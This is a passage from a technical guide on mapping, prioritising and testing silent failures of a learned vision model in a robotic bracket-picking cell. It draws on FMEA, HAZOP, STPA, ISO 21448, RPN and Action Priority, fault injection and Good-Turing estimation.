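Plants often avoid these stops by muting the curtain, which means suspending it briefly while other sensors confirm that a cart is passing through. A person who follows the cart closely may then enter without stopping the robot. A learned model could detect that person, as well as someone already inside the cell but outside the scanner's field of view.

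The strongest objection to relying on a learned model to detect people is the lack of proof that it is reliable enough. A manufacturer can calculate how often a relay or an output is likely to fail, but a learned model's miss rate depends on people's clothing and posture, the lighting and the rest of the image. A miss rate measured under one set of conditions may not apply to another, and a software update can change it again. Rare cases, such as a person lying on the floor, are also difficult to test and may be among the most dangerous.

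How much these weaknesses matter depends on the model's role. A model that detects 999 of 1,000 people adds protection if it watches the opening only while the curtain is muted, because the curtain offers none then. If it replaced the curtain, one person in 1,000 could enter without stopping the robot. On present evidence, a plant has good reason to let a learned model trigger additional stops, but not to let it cancel a stop or permit a restart.

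Even an additional detector has drawbacks. False alarms stop production, and workers may become less careful if they assume the system will catch every mistake, a risk National Law Review also describes. Because the detector would still be meant to protect people, in the EU it would probably count as a safety component and might need assessment by a notified body. The cost could discourage some plants from adding a detector that would have made the cell safer.

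## How to build a failure scenario map

A failure scenario map is a table or diagram that traces each failure from its trigger, through the model's error and the signals shown, to the physical consequence and the first point of detection. In the bracket cell, one row might start with glare on a bracket and end with detection at the assembly station an hour later. The map helps a plant find failures that existing checks would miss and decide where to add new checks.

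No standard appears to define "failure scenario mapping". The most likely place for a definition would be IEC 60812, the international standard for failure modes and effects analysis. The contents list of its British edition, BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), includes boundaries and scenarios, detection methods, and local and final effects, but no failure scenario map. The term is a working name for a practice that combines parts of established hazard analyses.

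The map is similar to existing scenario-based methods of risk analysis. Kmenta and Ishii's *Scenario-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Using Expected Cost* organises the analysis around scenarios because engineers otherwise analyse each system level and life-cycle phase separately, which makes related risks hard to bring together. In the space industry, ECSS's *Space product assurance* defines a "hazard scenario" along with detection, reaction and propagation times, which resemble the delays a factory map needs to include.

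### Effects and detectability from FMEA

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each part of a product or process can fail, what could cause the failure and what effects it would have. For the wrong-hand bracket, the cause could be glare, the failure mode is the wrong label, and the effect is a spoiled assembly. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, notes that one event can be a cause, a mode or an effect, depending on which part of the chain the team is analyzing. The engineer who trained the model sees the wrong label as an effect, while the worker at the assembly station sees it as a cause. A map keeps the whole chain in one row, so the engineer and the worker can discuss the same failure.

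The most useful part of FMEA for silent failures is the detection rating, in which the team judges how likely the existing controls are to reveal the failure or its cause. A wrong-hand bracket gets a poor rating even though every device works.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concludes that existing FMEA methods should apply to learned software. Machine learning has some faults of its own, such as errors in the training set, but according to the paper they all lead to one type of failure, "an incorrect output for some input". This single failure mode is too coarse for a map, because an empty list and a wrong hand have different consequences. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) separates missed objects from misclassified ones and suggests adding a generic "unknown failure mode" for anything the team has not thought of.

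*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applied a simplified FMEA to a medical process and found that the learned system fitted in smoothly. On the first pass, the analysts ignored existing quality checks to avoid bias. They warn that a full FMEA of a complex process can take a long time. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) used FMEA to study the cameras of self-driving cars. Starting from the camera in this way could help a plant identify a dirty lens as a possible cause of failure, which a team that looked only at the model might overlook.

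FMEA is weaker for failures that require several events to coincide, a limitation Barsalou also mentions. For example, the bracket model might confuse left-hand and right-hand brackets only when a bracket is tilted and the sun is shining into the bin. The detection rating also doesn't show how long detection takes, so failures found after an hour and after a month could both receive a 9.

### Guide words from HAZOP and CV-HAZOP

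A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, helps a team think of possible wrong answers. Imperial Chemical Industries developed it in the 1960s for chemical plants. The team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with a process property such as flow, and discusses what each combination would mean. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applied the method to a dam's gate controls, using guide words to describe deviations in sensor readings, control signals and actuator responses. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) treats each function as a node and also analyses the data passed between nodes, such as the result the vision system sends to the PLC.

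The standard guide words need some interpretation. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) found no standard guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer systems, on a robot that supports breast screening. The study extended SHARD's guide word "value" to cover misinterpreted sensor data and excessive force. SHARD's usefulness still depends on how creatively analysts apply the guide words.

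The bracket model makes three decisions: which brackets are in the bin, whether each one is left- or right-handed, and how it lies. Applying eight guide words to each decision gives 24 combinations, and the table shows nine useful ones.

| Decision | Guide word | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which brackets are in the bin? | No | The list is empty although brackets remain |
| Which brackets are in the bin? | More | The list includes a reflection |
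| Which brackets are in the bin? | As well as | One bracket appears twice, once as each hand |
| Which brackets are in the bin? | Part of | The outline covers only half of a bracket |
| Which hand is it? | Reverse | A right-hand bracket gets the label "left" |
| Which hand is it? | Other than | A part from another order gets the label "left" |
| How does it lie? | Where else | The position is a few millimetres off |
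| How does it lie? | Reverse | The bracket comes back turned by 180 degrees |
| How does it lie? | Late | The pose comes from an old image |

These words describe errors in the result, but not the conditions in front of the camera that cause them. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, adapted HAZOP to computer vision by dividing the path of the image into seven locations, including light sources, objects, the camera's optics and electronics, and the algorithm. They described these locations with 52 parameters and combined each with 17 guide words. The 884 combinations produced 947 meaningful entries, because one combination can have several meanings. The work took a year. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a later description of the checklist, reports over 1,000 entries.

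Several entries apply to a bin of metal parts. "As well as", applied to an object's reflectance, describes a surface that is both shiny and dull, and its glare can distort recognition. When similar objects are arranged in a regular pattern, an algorithm can confuse one with another. Reflections inside the lens can project the outline of the aperture into the image, and the software may mistake it for an object.

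Zendel and colleagues tested the checklist on stereo matching, which calculates distance from the differences between two camera images. Six experts considered 289 of the 947 entries relevant and looked for them in three public image collections. The collection of street scenes covered 76 of them, or about 26%, and the two indoor collections covered fewer. All three often lacked effects from several light sources, which would matter for a bin lit by several lamps.

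The experts then outlined the areas that contained a listed hazard, and the researchers ran six algorithms on the images. For every algorithm and collection, the error rate in the outlined areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate in the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had error rates similar to the whole image, so the size of the areas did not explain the difference. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) confirmed with nine algorithms that images with listed hazards tend to be more difficult. These were stereo algorithms, not part detectors, so the results support using the checklist to find triggering conditions but do not measure how those conditions affect a bracket model.

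HAZOP can give questionable results when the boundary is too wide or vague, or when the team has too many or too few guide words (*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, 2016).

### False beliefs in the controller

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) attributes accidents to inadequate control rather than to chains of component failures, according to *RL-STPA* (2026). This suits silent failures, in which no component has failed. Analysts define the losses to prevent, draw the control loops, look for unsafe control actions, work out why they might occur, and derive safety requirements.

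*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists four types of unsafe control action. The bracket cell examples concern spoiled assemblies and lost parts because the method also applies to losses other than injuries.

- The controller doesn't provide a necessary action. The PLC orders no further pick although brackets remain in the bin.
- The controller provides an action that causes harm. The robot loads a right-hand bracket into the left-hand nest.
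- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The robot loads the bracket before the washer that belongs underneath.
- The action lasts too long or stops too soon. The gripper opens before the bracket has reached its seat.

A controller chooses its actions using a process model, its internal picture of the equipment and parts. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes how feedback updates this model in surgical robots and how flaws in the model can lead to unsafe actions. In the bracket cell, a wrong label makes the PLC's process model show a left-hand bracket in the gripper when the bracket is right-hand. The gripper's width reading can't correct the error, because both types of bracket have the same width. Drawing this control loop would show an engineer that no feedback measures which type the robot is holding.

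*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also separates unsafe actions issued by a controller from correct actions that the equipment carries out badly. A bracket that slips out of the gripper after a correct detection is the second kind. A map of model errors can leave it out, but should note it if it produces the same signals as a model error.

Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 studies that applied STPA to learned systems. Driverless cars were the most common subject, but some studies covered groups of mobile robots or robots that work beside people. Only two analysed the development process as well as operation. All 31 treated the learned model as a single component. Qi's team argues that this can hide the cause of an error, which may lie in the data or the training. For example, if a technician swapped the two labels in the training images, nobody could find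 the cause by studying the cell in operation.

DeepSTPA extends STPA by adding control loops for data preparation, training, and the layers inside the model. The evaluation mainly compared its control structure with the one in an earlier STPA study of automatic emergency braking. A larger structure can reveal more unsafe actions, but finding more of them does not prove that the analysis would prevent more accidents. STPA also identifies worst cases and doesn't supply the delay or the number of parts affected.

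### Triggering conditions from ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault, defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction by the system. It acts together with a weakness in the model or its specification. Low sun is harmless if the bracket model handles it, but a model that doesn't may still work for years until someone installs a window that lets the sun in. The map therefore needs separate columns for the condition and the error.

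*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how weather and lighting can cause perception errors, and proposes a monitor that learns readable rules from records of a model's behaviour. In the bracket cell, such a rule might be "results near the west wall are unreliable when the sun is low". A plant could use similar rules to base the triggering-condition column on evidence rather than guesses, but it would first need checked results from both good and bad conditions.

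ISO 21448 addresses harm to people, so it gives no method for tracing a wrong bracket through production. The plant has to build that part of the map from its own process.

### The procedure in eight steps

A small team can build the map if it includes people who know the robot, the PLC program, the model's training and the work at the assembly station.

1. **Bound the cell.** Write down which equipment, products and operating modes the map covers. The bracket map runs from the arrival of a bin to the finished assembly. If it ended at the fixture, it would leave out the station where workers find wrong-hand brackets. Functions that protect people need their own safety assessment, which the map can't replace.

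2. **List each decision the model makes.** Include decisions that are easy to overlook, such as the empty list that tells the PLC to change the bin. A learned control model has no list of objects, so the team has to work from the choices its movements imply, such as which bracket to pick and which nest to use.

3. **Derive the wrong answers with guide words.** Apply every word to every decision and remove only combinations that make no sense. Keep an error even if someone believes an existing sensor would catch it, and add one "unknown" entry for each decision.

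4. **Pair each wrong answer with its triggering conditions.** Look at the parts, lamps, lens, camera mount and training data. If glare and swapped training labels can both produce a wrong hand, give each its own row, because the remedies differ. Several causes may also act together. Zhou and colleagues recommend dealing first with the one that contributes most, which requires a correct diagnosis.

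5. **Record what the vision system, PLC and SCADA show.** Use the handshake signals from a real or simulated cycle where possible, and write "normal" if they match a correct cycle. Or proposes a record for each action that includes the observations, the estimated state, the active limits, the evidence, the decision and any fallback. A plant that kept such records could fill these columns without relying on memory.

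6. **Follow the part to the first detection point.** Walk along the line and find the first person or device that would observe a difference. A stored value doesn't count if no person or program looks at it. If there is no such place, write "none".

7. **Record the delay and the number of parts affected.** For a continuing error, multiply the picks per hour by the share affected and the delay in hours. Note separately how many parts someone would have to inspect. Also compare the time needed to detect and respond with the time before the damage occurs, because a check that comes after the bracket is welded can't save the assembly.

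8. **Assign a check, a response and an owner.** The owner should be one person with the authority to change the equipment. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the German car industry's quality centre, also calls for deadlines and for confirmation that each action worked.

### Six rows for the bracket cell

The example map describes the cell before the plant adds any new checks. The gripper reports whether it holds something, the PLC checks the handshake, and a worker inspects the assembly about an hour after the pick. No program evaluates trends in SCADA. The first part of the map covers the cause and the signals, with the guide word in brackets.

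| Failure | Decision | Wrong answer | Triggering condition | Vision system | PLC | SCADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-hand bracket | Which hand is it? | A right-hand bracket gets the label "left" (reverse) | Glare hides the edge that distinguishes the hands | Result ready, score 0.94 | Accepts class 1 | One more good part |
| Missed last part | Which brackets are in the bin? | The list is empty with three brackets left (no) | The brackets lie in the shadow of the bin wall | Result ready, empty list | Calls for a new bin | Normal bin change |
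| Phantom part | Which brackets are in the bin? | A reflection appears as a bracket (more) | A lamp reflects off the bin floor | Result ready, score 0.55 | Finds the gripper empty and retries | One more retry, no alarm |
| Shifted pose | How does it lie? | Every position is about 3.5 mm off (where else) | A knock turns the camera by a quarter of a degree | Normal poses and scores | Accepts positions inside the bin | Good parts |
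| Unknown part | Which hand is it? | A thinner bracket from another order gets the label "left" (other than) | A stray part is in the supplier's bin | Result ready, score 0.91 | Accepts class 1 | One more good part |
| Gradually dirty lens | Which hand is it? | The model swaps the labels more and more often (reverse) | An oil film builds up over weeks | Normal results, slowly falling scores | Accepts the results and receives no scores | Good parts |

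The second part follows the bracket and assigns the work.

| Failure | Physical consequence | First detection point | Delay | Parts affected | Check to add | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-hand bracket | The bracket goes into the wrong nest and spoils an assembly | Assembly station | About 1 hour | 1, with up to 600 to inspect | Extra pin and seat sensor | Stop before clamping and remove the bracket | Fixture engineer |
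| Missed last part | The bin leaves with brackets inside | None | No limit | 3 per affected bin | Scale under the bin | Hold the bin and take an image with a longer exposure | PLC engineer |
| Phantom part | The gripper closes on air | Gripper width | 3 seconds | 0, but the cycle is lost | Hourly limit on retries | Retry, and call maintenance above the limit | Maintenance lead |
| Shifted pose | Brackets sit crooked in the fixture | Assembly station | About 1 hour | About 600 | Position of a fixed mark in each image | Stop and recalibrate | Robot engineer |
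| Unknown part | A bracket that is too thin goes into a finished assembly | None | No limit | 1 per stray part | Weight removed from the bin at each pick | Put the part in a reject tray | Quality engineer |
| Gradually dirty lens | Wrong-hand brackets become more frequent | None for the lens | No limit | About 60 extra in four weeks | Weekly trend in the contrast of the fixed mark | Clean the lens and recheck the mark | Maintenance lead |

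Three rows have no detection point. The missed brackets leave with the bin, and nobody weighs it or is assigned to look for the loss. The thin bracket has the same outline and holes as a normal one, so it passes the assembly station and could reach a customer. With the dirty lens, a worker does find wrong-hand brackets, but each looks like an isolated error and nothing links it to the lens. If these errors rise steadily from 6 to 12 a day over 20 working days, the lens causes about 60 extra errors.

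The phantom part is the least troublesome failure in the map. It counts as silent because no device raises an alarm, but the gripper detects it within 3 seconds and no part is damaged.

Reading down the column of checks can also reduce the equipment needed, because the same check may cover two rows. The scale under the bin can detect both brackets left behind and a thinner part, because picking a thinner part reduces the weight by 150 g instead of 180 g. A fixed mark on the bin frame can reveal both a turned camera and a film on the lens. If a camera 800 mm away turns by a quarter of a degree, the mark shifts by about 3.5 mm, or 7 pixels, while a film reduces the mark's contrast. Simple measuring software can evaluate the mark, so this check doesn't depend on the bracket model.

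These additions and the extra pin cover all five rows that the gripper doesn't. They still have gaps, since a foreign part of the right weight would pass the scale. The plant also has to test that each check reacts as shown on the map.

### Priority numbers and the objection to multiplying ranks

Few plants can act on every row at once. Teams traditionally choose which rows to address first by risk priority number (RPN). They rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect.

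Suppose the wrong-hand bracket has a severity of 7, an occurrence of 4 and a detection rating of 9:

RPN = 7 × 4 × 9 = 252

With the extra pin and seat sensor, the detection rating falls to 2:

RPN = 7 × 4 × 2 = 56

The model makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, and a wrong bracket that reached assembly would do the same damage. Only the detection score differs, so the difference in RPN shows the added risk of a failure that raises no alarm.

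Its arithmetic is much less sound. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) examines the method as the car industry used it, and its abstract calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Kmenta and Ishii object that "multiplying ranked values is not a valid operation". Ratings put failures in order, but a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4. In the medical FMEA, the occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to more than 5%. On a ten-point scale, the rating would rise tenfold over that range, while the frequency would rise at least 500-fold.

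Multiplication also gives very different failures the same number. Barsalou compares a failure rated 10, 6 and 2 with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, although one threatens someone's life and customers would hardly notice the other. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, so such ties are common.

The car industry has moved away from the RPN in stages. The Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States (AIAG, 2008) suggested in its FMEA manual that companies should not use the RPN as their main measure of risk. In 2019, AIAG and the German car industry association VDA published a handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority (AP). SAE International (2021) then added AP to its own FMEA standard.

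A team finds the AP by looking up the three ratings in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives severity the most weight and detection the least. The AP shows the priority of an action and doesn't measure the size of the risk. According to Barsalou, a high AP requires an action or a documented reason why the current controls are enough. A medium AP should have one or the other, and a low AP requires neither.

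The table applies both methods to the bracket map. The ratings are invented, and every row without a detection point gets a detection rating of 10.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-hand bracket | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 | High |
| Wrong-hand bracket, with extra pin | 7 | 4 | 2 | 56 | Medium |
| Missed last part | 3 | 4 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| Phantom part | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | Low |
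| Shifted pose | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 | Medium |
| Unknown part | 8 | 2 | 10 | 160 | Medium |
| Gradually dirty lens | 7 | 5 | 10 | 350 | High |

The missed last part has a higher RPN than the shifted pose but a lower AP, because a few lost brackets matter less than 600 crooked ones. If a thin bracket could break and injure someone, that failure's severity would rise to 9 or 10 and its AP would rise from medium to high.

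AP doesn't necessarily reduce the workload. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100. Only 3,199 had a high AP, but about 5,300 had a high or medium one. Barsalou used the limit of 100 only for comparison and advises against fixed RPN limits in practice. The simulation made every rating equally common, so a real plant's figures would differ.

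AP has its own serious drawback for silent failures. A failure with a severity of 6 and an occurrence of 3 has a low AP at every detection rating, whether a sensor reveals it immediately or nobody ever finds it. A team that worked only on high and medium priorities could leave such a row without a detection point indefinitely. It makes sense to review all rows marked "none" separately, whatever their AP. Their occurrence ratings are also the least certain, because nobody can count failures that go unnoticed.

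The AIAG and VDA handbook partly addresses this problem. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* describes a supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response, and SAE International's version includes criteria for rating how often a failure occurs and how well the system monitors it. A team using either still needs to know what the monitoring measures. Otherwise, the team could give the handshake a good rating because it checks every cycle, even though it can't distinguish left from right.

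Kmenta and Ishii's scenario-based method uses expected cost instead of multiplying ranks. If the bracket cell makes six wrong-hand errors a day and each costs €40 to rework, they cost €240 a day. If five bins a day leave with three brackets worth €2 each, the loss is €30 a day. The wrong-hand errors are then eight times as expensive, although their RPN is only about twice as high. The plant can compare the €240 directly with the price of a pin and a sensor. Calculating expected cost requires real frequencies and costs, which a new cell doesn't have, so AP is a reasonable starting point until the first months of records are available.

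## Testing the map and keeping it current

Each row of a failure scenario map is a prediction about what the cell will do. In the row for the wrong-hand bracket, the prediction is that when glare makes the model return "left" for a right-hand bracket, the PLC will accept the result, SCADA will count a good part, and a worker will find the spoiled assembly about an hour later. Any part of this prediction can be wrong, so the plant has to test it by causing the condition or the error on purpose and recording which signals change and when. Engineers call this fault injection.

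A plant can inject a fault into the image, the bin, or the data the vision system sends to the PLC.

| Test | What the plant changes | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Stored images, which software darkens, blurs or smears | Whether the condition causes the model's error, and with what score | Everything after the vision system |
| Known wrong parts | The contents of the bin | The whole row, from the camera to the detection point | Errors that these parts do not trigger |
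| False results | The class, position or list that the PLC receives | The signals, the consequence and the delay | Whether the model ever makes this error |

### Altered images

Replaying images takes little time because the robot doesn't have to move. At 0.85 seconds per image, 1,000 images take about 14 minutes. It makes sense to start with images the model gets right and strengthen the change in steps. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the accuracy of several detectors fell steadily as most kinds of image corruption became more severe. Testing in steps therefore shows how dark an image can get before the bracket model fails, which a single very dark image can't show.

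The test should also include slight changes to the images. In *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), camera noise made a detector for industrial parts miss every part in one example image. In another image, a change too small to see made the detector confuse similar-looking parts.

Software can also search for the smallest change that causes an error. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that find screws for a robot at the Danish Technological Institute. The test software added a soft-edged spot of colour to each image, kept the spots that impaired detection the most with the least visible change, and varied them over 500 rounds. It produced 320,800 altered images from 802 originals. The models failed on 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4% of the altered images, compared with 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% when the software placed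 spots at random.

These figures are not production error rates, because Isaku and colleagues searched for failures and took most of the original images from the models' training data. They also tested the models without the rest of the cell, so the share of failures that would have triggered an alarm is unknown. One model's confidence score moved by more than 0.05 on 17.8% of the images that passed, which suggests that a slightly stronger change to the image could cause an error.

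### Known wrong parts

To test the map with real parts, someone puts a right-hand bracket into a bin of left-hand ones, or adds a thin bracket from another order. Each planted part needs a mark on a side the camera can't see, because the model might react to a visible mark. Someone also has to count the planted parts in and out, because according to the map, a thin bracket could reach a customer.

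*FactoryBench* (2026) tested two robot arms with 27 kinds of deliberately caused physical fault while the arms moved parts, drove screws and inserted pegs. It recorded 8,983 runs, including normal ones. For some faults, such as a misaligned peg or a gripper that activated wrongly, the controller had no well-defined error code, and experts had to write the recovery instructions. The benchmark doesn't give the share of faulty runs that ended without an alarm.

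Choosing the parts is partly guesswork, but software can help. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a program that slightly deforms the digital model of an object until a robot can no longer grasp or insert it. The researchers confirmed on real robots that such shapes cause failures. A plant could use the same idea to decide which worn or bent brackets to put in the bin for the test.

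### False results at the interface

An engineer can place a small program between the vision system and the PLC that changes one field of the result. It might turn class 2 into class 1, add 3.5 mm to a position, or replace the list of detections with an empty one. The first runs should be in simulation. In the real cell, the robot should move slowly, with scrap brackets in the bin, nobody inside the fence and every safety function active. The program must never interfere with the safety signals, and the engineer has to remove it afterwards.

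Success in a simple simulation is weak evidence of success under more realistic conditions. *BT-Agent* (2026) tested software agents that control mobile robots, first in a text-only simulation and then in one with physics and camera images. Only 57.3% of the runs that succeeded in text also succeeded with physics. In the text version, the researchers could also inject false reports of success, for example when the robot had stopped short of a button. This kind of fault is the closest to a silent failure.

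The plant also has to check that the fault really occurred. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) ran 150 simulated episodes with a robot arm and set three delays for the sensor data, up to 1.5 seconds. The simulation had stored only 0.5 seconds of history, so the delay was 0.5 seconds at every setting. Joy found this by recording the actual delay. Without that record, the robot would have appeared able to cope with data three times as old.

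A frozen camera image is a useful test for a learned control model. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 450 simulated episodes per condition with two such models. Freezing one of the two cameras reduced the success rate to between 0% and 9.3%. When the wrist camera froze, the robot's movements stayed almost identical to normal ones for the first 20 steps but hardly resembled them by steps 50 to 79. A map row for this failure should therefore predict when the movements will change, because a test that stopped after 20 steps would miss the change.

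Suh and colleagues ran ten trials per condition on a real robot. When the image from the camera that viewed the whole scene was black, the robot completed nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine it touched something it should not have. A test record of task completion alone would have missed both contacts.

### How many failures go unnoticed

Few studies measure this share directly. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that passed a cube from one gripper to the other or inserted a peg. Bedi shifted the objects, changed their friction, and judged each run with a simple check of the robot's own motion data. Bedi kept 500 runs per task that this check had logged as successes, but 47.6% of those cube runs and 31.8% of those peg runs had actually failed.

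Bedi then trained detectors to find these false successes. Detectors using joint speeds found 97% of them in the cube task and 65% in the peg task, while those using a camera image of the final state found 99% and 94%. The joint-speed figures would probably be lower on a real robot, because they depend on differences of about one part in a thousand, which ordinary sensor noise would hide. False successes were common partly because the conditions were deliberately difficult and the check was loose.

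The best sensor for diagnosing a failure depends on the type of failure. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated thousands of failures with known causes and trained classifiers to identify the cause. When the robot couldn't find an object, classifiers using camera images identified the cause in 91% of cases. When an object slipped from the gripper, classifiers using images identified the cause in only 55% of cases, compared with 99% for those using force data.

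For failed placements, a camera-based classifier was right 99.8% of the time, but only 60.5% of the time from camera angles it had not trained on. It had learned where the container stood in the image. A plant could get a similarly misleading result if it tests a new check only under the conditions in which an engineer set it up.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports that automatic checks on software agents flagged 83% of faults injected into structured values but only 22% of those injected into plausible text. A wrong label, such as "left" on a right-hand bracket, resembles the second kind of fault because the value is permitted but false.

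### One row from prediction to corrected entry

Suppose the plant has added the extra pin and seat sensor to the left-hand nest. According to the row for the wrong-hand bracket, the bracket will now rest on the pin, the sensor will stay off, and the PLC will stop the cell before the clamp closes. The team tests the row with altered images, real brackets and false results. All figures are invented.

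| Prediction | Test | Recorded result | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on the distinguishing edge changes "right" to "left" | Software paints a bright spot over the edge in 200 stored images | The label changes in 46 images | No change |
| The wrong result has a score of 0.94 | The same images | The 46 scores range from 0.58 to 0.96 | Score between 0.58 and 0.96 |
| Glare in the bin has the same effect | An extra lamp shines on 100 right-hand brackets | The model labels 4 of them "left" | Add the lamp angle to the triggering condition |
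| The seat sensor stays off and the PLC stops the cell | A program changes class 2 to class 1 for 20 right-hand brackets | The PLC stops the cell 17 times, and 3 times the clamp closes | Usually detected after 5 seconds, otherwise at the assembly station after an hour |

The three missed brackets had tilted on the pin, which brought one edge close enough to switch the sensor. With six wrong-hand errors a day, a miss rate of 15% would let about one a day through, while the uncorrected map showed none. Because there were only twenty trials, the true miss rate could be between about 3% and 38%.

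The fixture engineer moves the sensor so that only a flat bracket can switch it, then repeats the test. If the PLC stops the cell in all 59 trials, the plant can claim with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than 5% of wrong-hand brackets. At one trial every 30 seconds, this takes about half an hour.

### Scenarios that software generates

Teams tend to test the conditions they have already thought of, but software can try combinations nobody would choose. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated robots that moved cardboard boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. A search program varied the light and the position and rotation of the boxes, and built on the scenes where the model's estimates were worst. The baseline was a set of random scenes.

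A failed test doesn't always belong in a map of model errors. With a two-finger gripper, only 61 of 2,184 tests failed, and in 40 of those failures the model had located the boxes accurately enough. With a suction gripper, 1,326 of 2,175 tests failed, and the model's output was wrong in 97.4% of those failures.

The simulator had the true position of every box, so it could check each result automatically. The program penalised or excluded scenes with overlapping boxes or boxes outside the camera's view. After retraining the models on images from the failed tests, the researchers replayed those tests and more than 99% passed. This shows that the repair worked on scenes the models had just been trained on, but it is weaker evidence that the repair works on new ones.

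Image-editing models can create test conditions without a simulator. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited real robot images to change the lighting, the background or nearby objects. For each image, the editing model produced four versions, and a vision-language model picked the most accurate or rejected all four. They then predicted the robot's success rate from how unusual the edited images were for its control model.

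More than 500 trials on real robots tested these predictions under twelve changed conditions. The predicted and actual success rates differed by 10 percentage points on average for one control model and 19 for another. Contrary to human expectations, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

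When a language model writes the scenarios, many of them may be unusable. In *Text2Scenario* (2025), which generated driving tests, 87.31% of the best model's scripts ran, while nearly all of those written by human experts did. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes whether a script runs as the weakest check. The robot must also be able to complete the task, and what counts as completing it must match what the tester intended. The survey cites a test of 30 generated tasks in which three users reported pass rates of 80%, 63% and 41%, so the result may depend heavily on who does the checking.

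Some systems let the same model write both the scenario and its test. If that model confused the left-hand and right-hand brackets, the test could contain the same mistake and miss it. *BT-Agent* used AI only to help propose and describe tasks. People reviewed what the tasks meant and which answers were accepted, and a script ran a reference solution to confirm each task was possible. For the bracket cell, a person should at least confirm which bracket is correct in every generated scene.

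### Failures nobody has listed

A plant can't count the failures missing from its map, but its incident records give a clue. The Good-Turing estimate uses the number of types that appear exactly once:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types recorded once / all recorded failures

Suppose the plant has recorded 40 failures, and 6 of them are the only example of their type. The estimated chance that the next failure will be a new type is 6 / 40 = 15%. This is because a record picked at random from the 40 has a 15% chance of being a different type from the other 39, and the next failure should be new about as often.

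According to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014), Alan Turing and Irving Good developed Good-Turing estimation at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953. *STADS* (2018) applies the method to software testing to estimate how likely the next random test is to reveal something new.

The estimate assumes that failures are independent and come from the same mix of causes as before. If one oil film on the lens caused 12 of the 40 failures, the team should count those 12 as one. That leaves 29 records and raises the estimate to 21%. A deliberate search for difficult images changes the mix of causes, so its results don't belong in the count.

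The estimate also depends on how the team defines a type. If the team decides that two of the six single failures are the same type, only four remain and the estimate falls to 10%. The team should settle its types before calculating the estimate. A "new" type here is one that is new to the records, though the map may already have a row for it.

Unrecorded silent failures usually make the estimate too low, because failures that nobody notices are the ones most likely to be of unrecorded types. Suppose 20 more failures went unnoticed while the plant recorded its 40, and half of such failures are of types missing from the records. The chance that the next failure is new is then:

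(40/60) × 15% + (20/60) × 50% ≈ 27%

The plant can't calculate this figure from its records, since it doesn't know the 20 or the half. It can reduce the bias by adding failures from random audits, which also find errors that no alarm or worker would have reported.

### Changes that reopen the map

A test result applies to the cell as it was on that day. The table lists the changes that most often affect a row.

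| Change | What may no longer be true | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Which errors the model makes, and with what scores | All stored test images and every image from a past incident |
| New part | The labels, the weights and the fit of the pins | Known wrong parts, including the old part |
| New lamp | Where glare and shadows fall | New images from every area of the bin |
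| New camera position | The positions, the limits of the range check and the view of the fixed mark | Calibration, then picks from measured positions |
| New confidence threshold | The balance between missed and phantom objects | Stored images, with both kinds of error counted |

A new model version needs the widest retest. When Isaku and colleagues applied the spots they had found with one screw detector to another, the second model failed on 0.8% to 29.8% of the images, compared with 15.2% to 42.9% for the original models. The typical error also differed: two of the models mostly mislabeled screws, while the third mostly put the box in the wrong place. An update could likewise change the typical error from wrong-hand brackets to wrong poses, and the plant would need different checks.

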